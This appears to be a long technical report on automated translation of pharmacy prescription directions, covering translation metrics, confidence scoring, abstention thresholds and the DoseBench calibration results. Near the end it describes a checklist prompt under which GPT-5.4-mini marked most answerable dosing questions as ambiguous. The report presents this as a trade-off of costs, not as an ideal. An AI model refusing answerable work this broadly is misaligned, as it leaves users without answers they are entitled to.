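A system can sometimes supply a missing detail correctly. MEDIC looks it up in its catalog, but a language model that has only the text will tend to choose the most common option, such as "by mouth", which is usually a good guess but is wrong for a suppository. The chat models also tended to make the same wrong guess, so a pharmacy that accepted a direction whenever two of them agreed would have accepted several of these errors.

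The changed doses and frequencies were the most dangerous errors. Claude 2.1 performed best with ten worked examples in its prompt, and even then it produced 4.38 times as many near misses as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 3.13 to 6.64). For near misses that pharmacists rated clinically severe, the ratio was 5.87 (2.1 to 19.0). The added bedtime insulin could have killed a patient, especially one who also took long-acting insulin at that hour. We cannot tell from the ratio how often Claude 2.1 made an error this serious, because the counts are confidential.

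### How much the prompt explains

The prompt told the model to act as a pharmacist, gave it the prescriber's direction and asked for the most standard and accurate version, "with no more information available". The model was to print only the suggested direction, in double quotes. A model that followed these instructions could not decline, ask a question or mark a doubtful word.

The prompt also left out the name of the medicine, which even a pharmacist would need to write a safe label for "500 mg before procedure".

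The severity figures give a rough idea of how much the lack of an option to decline mattered. Splitting them as for T5, with MEDIC's severe near misses as 1 unit, gives Claude 2.1 5.87 units in total and 4.36 on the directions that MEDIC answered. That leaves 1.51 on those that MEDIC refused:

1.51 / 5.87 ≈ 26%

If Claude 2.1 had declined exactly the directions that MEDIC refused, it would have avoided about a quarter of its severe near misses but still had more than four times as many as MEDIC. By contrast, about 62% of T5's near misses of all kinds were on the refused directions. The estimate for Claude 2.1 is imprecise because both ratios have wide intervals. Claude 2.1 could also have avoided more near misses by declining more directions. MEDIC answered some incomplete directions only because its catalog supplied the missing part, and a model without the catalog would have had good reason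 to decline those too.

Pais and colleagues tested the effect of the missing product information by repeating the examples with a prompt that described the medicine, its strength, the components its directions need and the preferred wording. All the models improved, most clearly on two examples, including one where the original prompt had led all three to imply a tablet or capsule. The input that T5 had turned into an unrelated direction remained difficult. The richer prompt still required the models to return one direction and nothing else, and the researchers report no trial in which the models could decline.

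Neither handicap makes it acceptable for a model to omit timing instructions that the prescriber wrote. The bedtime insulin case is harder to judge because the original direction is not public.

### An earlier translator that could withdraw its output

In choosing a text generator as a benchmark, Amazon drew on earlier pharmacy research, including Lester and colleagues' 2021 comparison of human and machine editing. Another text generator, *PharmMT* (Li, Lester and colleagues, 2022), is a neural translator trained on the mail-order prescriptions that Zheng and colleagues had studied, with the medicine's name and strength placed before each direction. PharmMT compares the dose, frequency and duration in its translation with those in the original. If they differ, it discards the translation and instead applies more than 300 rules to put the prescriber's text into plainer words.

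The check rejected 4,027 (17%) of the 23,237 test directions that contained such components. A simpler version, which only looked for numbers in the translation that were absent from the original, rejected 1,390. It would miss a swap between the dose and the frequency if both numbers appeared in the original, and a change from "weekly" to "daily", which involves no number.

Two pharmacist trainees reviewed 300 of the final outputs. They judged 260 correct, 23 incomplete and 17 wrong. The wrong ones included translations of dose ranges, of "every day except Sundays" and of insulin doses that depend on blood sugar. The published figure of 94.3% usable as written or with minimal changes includes the 23 incomplete ones. The researchers could overlook omissions too. They present one nasal-spray translation as a success because it handles two senses of "spray" correctly, but it leaves out the prescriber's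 "for 90 days".

### Scores that overlook a wrong dose

Adding the check lowered PharmMT's scores on both standard measures of translation quality, from 67.2 to 66.2 out of 100 on BLEU and from 82.9 to 79.6 on METEOR. These measures compare the output with a human-written reference, so a system loses points for returning the prescriber's wording even when its own translation contains the wrong dose.

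BLEU counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference. If p₁ to p₄ are those four shares, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "take 1 tablet by mouth every 4 hours as needed for pain", which has 12 words, and two systems each make one change:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | B | BLEU |
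|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "take 1 tablet by mouth every 12 hours as needed for pain" | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 1 | 0.73 |
| "take 1 tablet orally every 4 hours as needed for pain" | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 4/8 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

The first output cuts the maximum from six tablets a day to two, yet it scores higher than the second, which is correct. If the second also said "when needed" instead of "as needed", no run of four words would match and its score would fall to zero. An output with the reverse error, "every 4 hours" instead of "every 12 hours", would also score 0.73, although the patient could take three times the intended amount. Pais and colleagues note that scores above 0.7 often count as close to human quality.

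METEOR matches single words, accepts synonyms and word stems, and deducts a little when matching words are out of order. By its original formula, the two outputs score about 0.91 and 0.84, so the wrong one still scores higher. Li and colleagues published a worse case, in which the reference called for one tablet every morning and every evening. One output replaced "and" with "&", and another changed the dose to 10 tablets. Both had a BLEU score of 0.70, but the tenfold overdose had a METEOR score of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the output with the ampersand.

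T5 also scored slightly higher than MEDIC on both measures but produced more near misses. In *An AI “Copilot” Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk* (Waikar, 2025), Mohsen Bayati said that translation accuracy was "not the right metric" and that the clinical question was which outputs were safer.

Newer evaluations often use a second language model to grade medical answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. This method can still miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into otherwise unchanged answers and found that the scores often stayed the same. In one illustration, a hundredfold dose error made no visible difference to the score. Clinical reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of the inserted errors serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked better when their criteria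 named specific facts to check. For directions, that would mean comparing the dose, route and frequency one by one, as PharmMT's check and MEDIC's flagging do.

### Why the answers carry no hedges

Language models learn by predicting text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word. Bayati's remark that training barely penalizes a change from "weekly" to "daily" follows from this formula.

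Suppose the correct direction is "take 20 mg by mouth once weekly", and the model gives "weekly" and "daily" a 50% chance each. The penalty for that word is −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69. An even split between "take" and "swallow" would incur the same penalty, though confusing those two words is harmless. Training averages the penalty over all the words in the data. If directions averaged seven words and one direction in 10,000 had this weekly/daily split, it would add only about 0.00001 to the average. Other improvements would usually reduce the average more.

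The model's probabilities reflect the uncertainty, but the text it generates contains either "weekly" or "daily" and no sign that the choice was close. T5's training data had no examples of doubt or refusal, because each of its 1.5 million training pairs ended in a direction that a pharmacist had approved.

Chat models are trained further after they learn to predict text, and this training could have taught them to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests discourage declining. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may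 still rank it below an answer that contains errors.

Developers often train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, which may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A made-up but plausible answer can then earn a higher reward than one that expresses uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each test question. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. For the 99.5% threshold in the earlier example, the penalty is 0.995/0.005, or 199 points for each wrong direction. An ordinary accuracy test has no penalty for wrong answers.

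The argument is convincing as an account of incentives, but it does not establish how much of the problem in chat models comes from benchmarks. It explains little about T5, because the model's training pairs already explain why it fails to abstain.

### When a model may leave a blank

Some evidence suggests that a model will decline when the task allows it. GPT-4o gave a dose for 7,230 of roughly 8,950 test directions and left about 1,700 blank, according to the published counts from the Utah comparison, which included directions with no daily dose. It missed almost none of the doses that were there, so nearly all the blanks must have been correct. This is a fairly easy form of abstention because the dose was absent. The team had removed the few directions it considered ambiguous, so the result does not show that GPT-4o would detect two conflicting doses.

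Allowing a model to abstain may not be enough to make it do so. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers also point out that training after a model has learned to predict text has reduced some kinds of false answer, including common misconceptions. They add that models' internal activity contains information about whether an answer is likely to be right. If confidence scores based on this information were accurate enough, a pharmacy could use them to decide when to withhold a suggestion.

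In the most useful experiment, researchers would give a current model the same 1,200 directions under four conditions, with or without the product information and with or without permission to decline, and count the severe errors and unnecessary refusals in each. This would separate the effects of the two handicaps in Amazon's prompt.

### Errors in tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies still find all four kinds of error, although most set different tasks from Amazon's. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of 38 medicines in the summer of 2025 and asked it to write a full order for each. Pharmacists found drug errors in six orders, and only 25 were free of both drug errors and poor abbreviations. The order for hydralazine, a blood-pressure medicine, specified two doses a day, but the pharmacists expected three or four. Another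 order listed one tablet when the stated dose required two. The GPT-4o error in Utah that halved a heart-failure dose also came from confusing tablets with milligrams.

A medicine's name alone does not determine the right order for a patient, but this prompt again required an answer. The study therefore tests what GPT-4o writes from memory, which matters most when a model fills in missing details by default. In a second experiment, Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o for every available form and strength of 290 medicines. It gave a fully correct list for 138 of them and listed 330 nonexistent products across the whole set. These errors are a strong reason to take a missing form from a catalog instead of from the model.

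Generative models also still omit information. GPT-4o's order for latanoprost eye drops omitted the strength. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a patient whose doctor had replaced atenolol with metoprolol, a similar drug. One model's discharge instructions left out every medication change. Another model's instructions mentioned metoprolol but not the need to stop atenolol, so a patient who relied on them might have taken both.

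In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026) asked 62 health professionals in Brazil to write prescriptions for simulated patients and then judge the instructions that a model added. The professionals did not know which model they were judging.

| Model | Could lead to incorrect use | Contradictory or vague | Unrelated or meaningless content |
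|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 15 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 7 of 66 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19 of 66 | 23 of 66 | 9 of 66 |
| Llama 3.1-8B with official drug leaflets | 19 of 66 | 11 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

ChatGPT-4.0 had a median quality score of 88 out of 100, but nearly a quarter of its instructions could have led to incorrect use. Giving Llama the leaflets halved the number of contradictory or vague instructions but did not reduce the number that could lead to incorrect use. These rates are approximate because the professionals often disagreed with one another and some scenarios had only one judge per model.

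The Brazilian study and the GPT-4o experiments both used models well behind the best of late 2026. They show that these errors persisted in models newer than those of 2023, but they do not establish how often the strongest current models would make them on pharmacy directions.

*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, a November 2026 study, used recent software but very small models, because they had to run on a phone. The first version of the system sometimes listed text from the clinic's letterhead as a medicine or repeated a made-up drug from the examples in its prompt. Fixed rules that removed unsupported names cut these unsafe outputs from 45 to 1 without removing a correct medicine. However, the test covered only 49 photographs of 15 synthetic prescriptions, and the system found few medicines even before this filtering.

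One of the rules was meant to correct the model's output instead of discarding it. It replaced the frequency and duration with values that appeared within 50 characters of the medicine's name, and sometimes took them from the next prescription line. The rule caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines.

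## A French parser that scores its own output

One way to get a confidence score is to train a second program to predict when the first is wrong. Posos, a company in Paris, did this for the French hybrid system mentioned earlier. In *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français*, Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025) describe the system's three parts: a parser, a model that scores the output, and a language model that takes over when the score is low.

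French pharmacies have a use for such software. Prescribers have had to issue digital prescriptions since December 31, 2024, but the directions still arrive unstructured. Writing for the French health authority in *Structuration de la posologie des médicaments*, Mohammad (2025) explains that pharmacists must retype the directions for their software to use them, which creates a risk of error. The authority has now set requirements for a structured format, but rarer directions will stay as text, as will amounts with no fixed size, such as a *noisette* (a hazelnut-sized dab) of ointment.

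### The parser

Posos's parser combines rules with a neural entity tagger trained on 1,699 sentences from prescriptions. In "3 cp le matin" (three tablets in the morning), the tagger identifies a dose and a time of day, and a rule derives a frequency of once a day. The parser outputs a record with separate fields for the amount, unit, frequency, duration and any condition, such as "si besoin" (if needed).

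The test set has 129 sentences from scanned, typewritten prescriptions. A reading counts as correct only if every field matches the human annotation, so even harmless mismatches count as errors. For example, Bobkova and colleagues criticize the language model for turning the date 15/11/2022 into 2022/11/15, although their own published format puts the year first.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The scoring model follows a method from *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021). Posos ran the parser on 600 sentences and had people mark each output correct or incorrect. It then trained an ensemble of boosted-tree models to predict those marks from the sentence and the output. A boosted-tree model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones.

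Each model in the ensemble estimates the chance that the parser's output is wrong. Call these estimates p₁ to p_M and their average P. The entropy of an estimate, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives even odds. Lahoti and colleagues use these quantities to separate three kinds of uncertainty:

- Model uncertainty is P itself. It is high when the parser fails in a predictable way.
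- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of H(p₁) to H(p_M). It is high when similar inputs sometimes produce correct outputs and sometimes wrong ones.
- Epistemic uncertainty is H(P) minus the aleatoric part. It is high when the models disagree, typically because they have seen few similar examples.

The table applies these definitions to three directions. The estimates are invented, but the first two directions come from Bobkova and colleagues.

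| Direction | Estimated chance of error | Model | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lactulose 10 g : si besoin", where the parser tends to miss the condition | Every model says 90% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0 |
| "ampoute, 1 fois par trimestre besoin", a garbled scan of "one ampoule once a quarter if needed" | Every model says 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Une noisette matin et soir", if the 600 sentences contained nothing like it | Half say 5%, half say 95% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

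Each kind of uncertainty has a different remedy. Developers can add a rule for "si besoin", a person can check the garbled scan against the original, and annotators can label more directions that use *noisette*. The three values could help a pharmacy route doubtful directions, but Posos merges them into one score.

Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on images and tables of data, not prescriptions. In 26 of 27 comparisons, the combined score matched or beat the classifier's own confidence as a way to decide which cases to hand over. The epistemic part was less dependable. It scored between 0.48 and 0.91 at picking out unfamiliar inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

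Their formula for the combined score also has a flaw. Its three parts add up to P + H(P), which peaks when P is two-thirds, so above that point the score falls as an error becomes more likely. An output that is certain to be wrong gets a risk score of 1, the same as one with a 23% chance of being wrong. Bobkova and colleagues do not give the formula for their own score, which, unlike the risk score, is higher for more reliable outputs. They also do not report whether outputs scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

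### One direction through the routing

The language model is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model now several generations old. It got 42% of the test sentences right with a simple prompt and 73% with a much more elaborate one. Training it further on about 1,200 directions, with part of the elaborate prompt included, raised the figure to 84%.

The lactulose direction might pass through the system as follows, with invented scores:

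1. The parser reads the direction but misses "si besoin", so its record makes an optional medicine look like a regular one.
2. The scoring model gives this record 0.55. Because that is below 0.8, the system sends the direction to Gemini.
3. Gemini returns a record that includes the condition, and the scoring model gives it 0.72.
4. The system returns Gemini's record because 0.72 is higher than 0.55.

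The outcome is good, but the record the system returned also scored below 0.8. The system would still have returned it if the scores had been 0.15 and 0.10.

Gemini makes different mistakes. It read "Prendre 2 gélules le matin et le soir" (take two capsules in the morning and evening) as two capsules once a day, half the prescribed amount. If the parser read this correctly but its output scored 0.75 and Gemini's scored 0.78, the system would replace the correct reading with Gemini's wrong one.

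### Eight more sentences right

The parser alone was right on 85% of the 129 test sentences, Gemini on 84% and the combination on 91%. The combination got 117 or 118 sentences right, seven or eight more than the parser's 110. The 95% confidence interval for the combination's accuracy runs from about 84% to 95%.

That interval includes the parser's 85%. A paired comparison would be more informative because both systems processed the same sentences, but Bobkova and colleagues report only the totals. If the combination corrected eight of the parser's errors and introduced none, a gain this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.008). If it corrected 11 and introduced three, the evidence would be weaker (P = 0.06).

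The true gain may also be smaller. The team refined Gemini's prompt over many rounds but does not describe using a separate set of sentences to do so, or explain how it chose 0.8. If it used the test sentences for either purpose, 91% is too high.

Each of the 11 or 12 remaining errors arose in one of three ways: both systems were wrong, the scoring model passed a wrong parser output with a score of 0.8 or above, or it chose the wrong one of the two outputs. If the systems' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about three sentences, and the scoring model would have caused most of the other errors. But the systems' errors probably overlap more than that, because Gemini's training examples were the parser's outputs.

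### A score trained on another system's errors

The scoring model was trained only on the parser's outputs, but the system also uses it to score Gemini's. It may have learned that the parser often misses "si besoin", which is no reason to doubt Gemini's output. Its training data may also contain few records in which a morning-and-evening dose became a single daily one, if the parser rarely makes that mistake.

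The way Posos chose Gemini's training data makes this worse. The team started with more than 1,600 synthetic directions, ran the parser on them and kept the outputs that scored above 0.7. Gemini therefore learned to produce the kind of records that the scoring model rates highly. Any wrong records that scored above 0.7 stayed in the training data, and the scoring model is unlikely to detect those errors when Gemini repeats them.

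A score can transfer between systems if its training includes several of them. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one model to predict the errors of eight language models. On two models left out of its training, it did about as well as or better than scorers trained on those models' own answers. Its predictions also improved when the input identified the model that produced each answer. For Posos, the equivalent would be to run Gemini on the 600 sentences, mark its outputs too, and add the name of the system as an input.

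The scoring model could also use more evidence. It receives the text from the scanning software, but not how clear the image was. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes a scorer that combines image quality, page layout and disagreement between repeated readings to rate data extracted from invoices. In its highest confidence band, 99.1% of the extracted values were right, compared with about 73% overall. Image quality would be especially useful for errors like "ampoute".

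### Adding a way to refuse

About 9% of the published system's outputs are wrong, and it has no way to withhold any of them. Bobkova and colleagues don't report how many sentences scored below 0.8, or how accurate the outputs were at each score. Without those figures, a pharmacy cannot tell whether withholding a tenth of the outputs would remove most of the errors or hardly any.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports the closest published figures. It tested a boosted-tree scorer that, like Posos's, reads only the input and the output. The small language model being scored was right on 81% of general questions. The scorer had to withhold a quarter of the answers for the rest to be 90% accurate, and 82% of them for the rest to be 95% accurate. A scorer that read the language model's internal state had to withhold only 38% to reach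 95%. Posos can't read Gemini's internal state, but it owns the parser and could use the tagger's internal values in the same way.

Prescription directions are shorter and more repetitive than those questions, so Posos's curve may look much better. The system would still need a second threshold, applied to whichever output it is about to return. When an output scored below that threshold, a person would receive the provisional reading and the original scan.

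Some directions could go to a person without passing through Gemini. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) studied chains of small and large language models in which the small one could pass a question to the large one if its confidence was low, or abstain at once if it was very low. Compared with abstaining only at the end of the chain, this cut costs by 13% and errors by 5% on average, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. Early abstention works because questions that are hard for small models tend to be hard for large ones too. In a pharmacy, it would suit a direction that contains no dose but not one in colloquial wording, which is hard for the parser but which Gemini often handles well.

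### Choosing the threshold

To set the threshold, Posos would need directions that it had not used to train or tune any part of the system. Suppose it annotated 1,000 of them, ran the whole pipeline and sorted the outputs by score. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Lowest score returned | Outputs returned | Wrong | Selective risk | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
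| No limit | 1,000 | 90 | 9.0% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 880 | 30 | 3.4% | 120 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 12 | 1.5% | 200 |
| 0.90 | 620 | 3 | 0.5% | 380 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 600 |

Under the earlier cost rule, with the same illustrative figures, raising the threshold is worthwhile when more than 1.5% of the extra outputs sent for review are wrong. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 180 reviews and removes nine errors (5%), so it is worthwhile. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 220 reviews and removes one error (0.45%), so it isn't. The best threshold in the table is therefore 0.90.

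A second threshold below 0.8 might not be enough. In this example, twelve wrong outputs scored 0.80 or higher, and a lower threshold would let all of them through.

The chosen threshold then needs a test on new directions, because it partly reflects luck in the first sample. Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for one of their scorers to give 97% accuracy, but on answers not used to set it, accuracy was 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended. Sample size also limits how precisely the error rate can be estimated. Three errors in 620 outputs is 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.25%.

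*RadAnnotate* (2026), a study of software that labels radiology reports, followed this procedure on a small scale. The researchers chose thresholds on 256 sentences and tested them on another 255. They set a separate threshold for each type of label. One type missed every accuracy target, so they sent every report containing it to a person. A pharmacy could treat tapers or weekly doses the same way.

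Thresholds also go out of date. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their best scorer to new sets of questions, it still ranked the answers fairly well, but the share that could be accepted at 95% accuracy fell from 62% to 21%, even with a newly chosen threshold. With the boosted-tree scorer, the share was only 0.4%. Xiao and colleagues found that their scorer's confidence estimates became much less accurate on a new dataset, but that recalibrating it on 5% of the new data restored most of the lost accuracy.

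Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose updating the thresholds automatically each time a person answers a question that the software declined. The pharmacy produces these answers anyway, but they cover only the declined directions, so they contain no information about errors in the outputs that the software returned.

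### Learning confidence from reviewers' corrections

In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (November 2026), Oni, Sengupta and colleagues built a confidence score directly from reviewers' corrections. They studied the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers divide such histories into numbered lines of therapy, and each change of drugs may or may not start a new line. The language model GPT-5-mini decided whether each of 780 changes did, and disagreed with the clinicians on 56.

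The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but only 5% of the errors. Repeats of the same drugs after a pause made up 6% of the changes but 23% of the errors, because the record often doesn't show whether the patient was resuming treatment or had relapsed.

The score uses this clustering. It groups the changes into patterns, such as drugs added or drugs repeated, and counts how clinicians have ruled on each pattern so far. If they have reviewed n changes in a pattern and called a of them new lines, the estimated share of new lines is

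r = (a + 1) / (n + 2)

If the model says "same line", r serves as the initial estimate, π, of the chance that it is wrong. If it says "new line", π is 1 − r. The score then takes account of how often clinicians have overturned that particular answer in that pattern. With e reversals in m reviews, the estimated chance of error is

p = (e + 4π) / (m + 4)

Suppose clinicians have reviewed 20 changes in a pattern and judged 18 to be new lines, so r is 19/22, or 0.86. The model labeled six of the 20 "same line", and clinicians overturned four of those labels. The next "same line" label has an estimated 75% chance of being wrong. The model labeled the other 14 "new line", and clinicians overturned none, so the next "new line" label has an estimated 3% chance of being wrong. To get the overall confidence for a patient, the researchers multiply the chances that each label is right.

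In the simulation, clinicians reviewed the patients with the least certain output first, seven at a time, and the score was recalculated after each round. They had to review 44.6% of patients to reduce the share with errors to 5%. Selecting patients by GPT-5-mini's stated confidence required reviewing 62.2%, so the new score reduced review by 28%. Random selection required 81.9%, and perfect knowledge of the errors would have required 29.8%.

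The researchers could identify the 5% point only because they already had the clinicians' answers. In practice, a team would have to rely on the score's own estimate of the remaining errors, which fell to 5% after review of about 56% of patients. The true figure was then 2.1%, so the estimate overstated the remaining errors. With the model's stated confidence, the estimate did not fall to 5% until 84% of patients had been reviewed. The score's advantage in practice may therefore be somewhat larger than 28%. However, all 100 simulated groups came from the same 136 patients, and no clinician used the system.

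The target is also too loose for medicine labels. Reviewers had corrected any errors for nearly half the patients, so an error rate of 5% across all patients means that about 9% of the unreviewed patients still had an error.

### What carries over to prescriptions

A pharmacy could keep similar counts for patterns in its directions, such as "two times of day", "only if needed" or "weekly dose". Separate counts for the parser and for Gemini would avoid judging one system by the other's errors. Staff could also see the reason for a low score, such as "reviewers changed nine of the last ten readings like this one".

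The formula for π would need to change, because a direction has many possible readings instead of two. The simplest substitute is to start every pattern at even odds, as the study does before any review. A pattern with no reversals in m reviews then has an estimated error rate of 2/(m + 4), which falls below the 1.5% threshold after 130 reviews. "One tablet by mouth once daily" would reach 130 reviews within days at a busy pharmacy. Rare directions would never reach that number and would always go to a person, unless the pharmacy grouped them into broader patterns, which could mix safe directions with dangerous ones.

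The method also assumes that reviewers are right. In the study, a clinician's decision counted as the truth. If a technician accepts a wrong reading out of habit, the pharmacy's counts will include it as correct, and the software will assign a higher confidence score to the same mistake.

Another problem is that staff stop reviewing patterns once they pass the threshold, so the counts stop changing. If a clinic's new software then starts using a familiar phrase in a different sense, the score will stay high. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people keep checking a fraction of the high-confidence answers. To measure how often the parser is wrong, reviewers would have to check a random sample without seeing the parser's reading.

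## Language models' confidence in dosing questions

Posos trained a separate model to score its parser, but a pharmacy can also gauge a language model's confidence from the model's own output. It can ask the model how confident it is, read the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. All three methods take little effort, but on dosing questions none has yet proved good enough to decide which answers a person should check.

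The most relevant test is DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen) and ibuprofen (Kousar, Han and colleagues, *Can I Take Another Dose?*, 2026). Of these questions, 145 come from Reddit, and most of the rest are adapted from public medical datasets. Two annotators labeled each question "yes" if the dosing rules allow the dose, "no" if they forbid it, and "ambiguous" if the question leaves out essential information or calls for clinical judgment. For example, a question about taking a second 500 mg of paracetamol is "ambiguous" if it doesn't say when the person took the first. The annotators agreed on 222 of the 230 questions.

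The DoseBench questions are consumers' questions rather than prescribers' orders, so they can show only so much about pharmacy software. They are about whether a dose is allowed, while a parser has to work out what the prescriber meant. For paracetamol, "Take 2,000 mg twice a day" is dangerous but easy to read. Half of the questions describe a forbidden dose and 18% are ambiguous, a mix that no pharmacy would see. The error rates therefore don't apply to prescription directions. The findings on how models behave when a fact is missing, and on whether their confidence falls when they are wrong, may still apply.

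### Eight models, three kinds of answer

Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. The standard prompt offered "ambiguous" as an answer, with instructions to choose it when the information was incomplete or conflicting.

| Model | Right | Forbidden doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognized | Agreement across runs | Mean stated confidence when right / wrong |
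|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 82.9% | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% | 86.0% | 0.79 / 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 16.7% | 90.6% | 0.89 / 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 85.1% | 0.86 / 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 19.0% | 80.5% | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% | 92.6% | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 0.87 / 0.78 |
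| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% | 93.6% | 0.92 / 0.86 |

A program that always answered "no" would be right 49.6% of the time, so the accuracy figures are poor. They also don't distinguish dangerous errors from safer ones. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved 55 of the 114 forbidden doses and GPT-5.6-terra approved 17. Most of GPT-5.6-terra's 104 errors were safer, such as answering "ambiguous" when the rules forbade the dose.

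Some of those errors may come from the labels. The annotators assumed a healthy adult unless the question suggested otherwise, and did not count a missing medical history as missing information. The standard prompt did not include these conventions, so a cautious response, such as a question about liver disease, could lose points. A false approval is not always an overdose, because the annotators applied each product's daily limit. For one brand of paracetamol that limit is 3,000 mg, although the general maximum is 4,000 mg.

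Kousar and colleagues also ran the two newest models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra, with their reasoning effort set to "none". Both might do better if they could work through the arithmetic first.

### Stated confidence, token probability and repetition

The models stated nearly the same confidence in wrong answers as in right ones. GPT-5.6-terra's stated confidence averaged 0.92 for right answers and 0.86 for wrong ones. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.234 to 0.405 across the eight models.

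One user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. GPT-4o-mini answered yes with a confidence of 9 out of 10, because the total of 4,000 mg was within the daily maximum. This answer did not account for the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. When another user asked about taking 1,500 mg at once, the model correctly answered no, also with a confidence of 9, so no confidence threshold can separate the two answers.

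Token probability did no better. The researchers asked the five openly available models to reply with a single letter for yes, no or ambiguous, and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. For Qwen2.5-32B, this probability averaged 0.96 when the letter was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. Calibration error ranged from 0.331 to 0.450. Both comparisons use averages, so they do not show whether the lowest scores would identify some of the errors. A risk-coverage curve would show this, but the study does not include one.

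Models that answered consistently were not necessarily correct. On average, 93.6% of GPT-5.6-terra's runs on a question agreed with its most common answer, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of questions. For every model, agreement exceeded accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. Disagreement between runs may still be a useful warning, although the study did not test whether questions with split answers had more errors.

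### What a checklist and a fact sheet change

Kousar and colleagues then tried three longer prompts. The first added a checklist for the model to follow, covering the strength, previous doses, timing, 24-hour total and any missing information. The second added a sheet of dosing facts for each product, and the third added both.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4-mini: right | Forbidden doses approved | Ambiguous recognized | GPT-5.6-terra: right | Forbidden doses approved | Ambiguous recognized |
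|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini approved no forbidden doses and recognized 40 of the 42 ambiguous questions, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%. It gave 71 right answers, only 31 of them on the 188 questions with a definite answer. Since it never approved a forbidden dose, it must have answered "ambiguous", or split its five runs, on at least 83 of the 114 questions about forbidden doses. It had largely stopped answering "no" as well as "yes". A program that always answered "ambiguous" would also approve no forbidden doses, and would be right 18.3% of the time.

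Whether this much abstention is excessive depends on the reviewer. If an error is 200 times as bad as a review, a model that is wrong on 38% of questions should answer almost none of them, and the abstention caused by the checklist is an improvement. But the software then saves almost no work, and reviewers who receive a long run of clear cases may stop looking closely.

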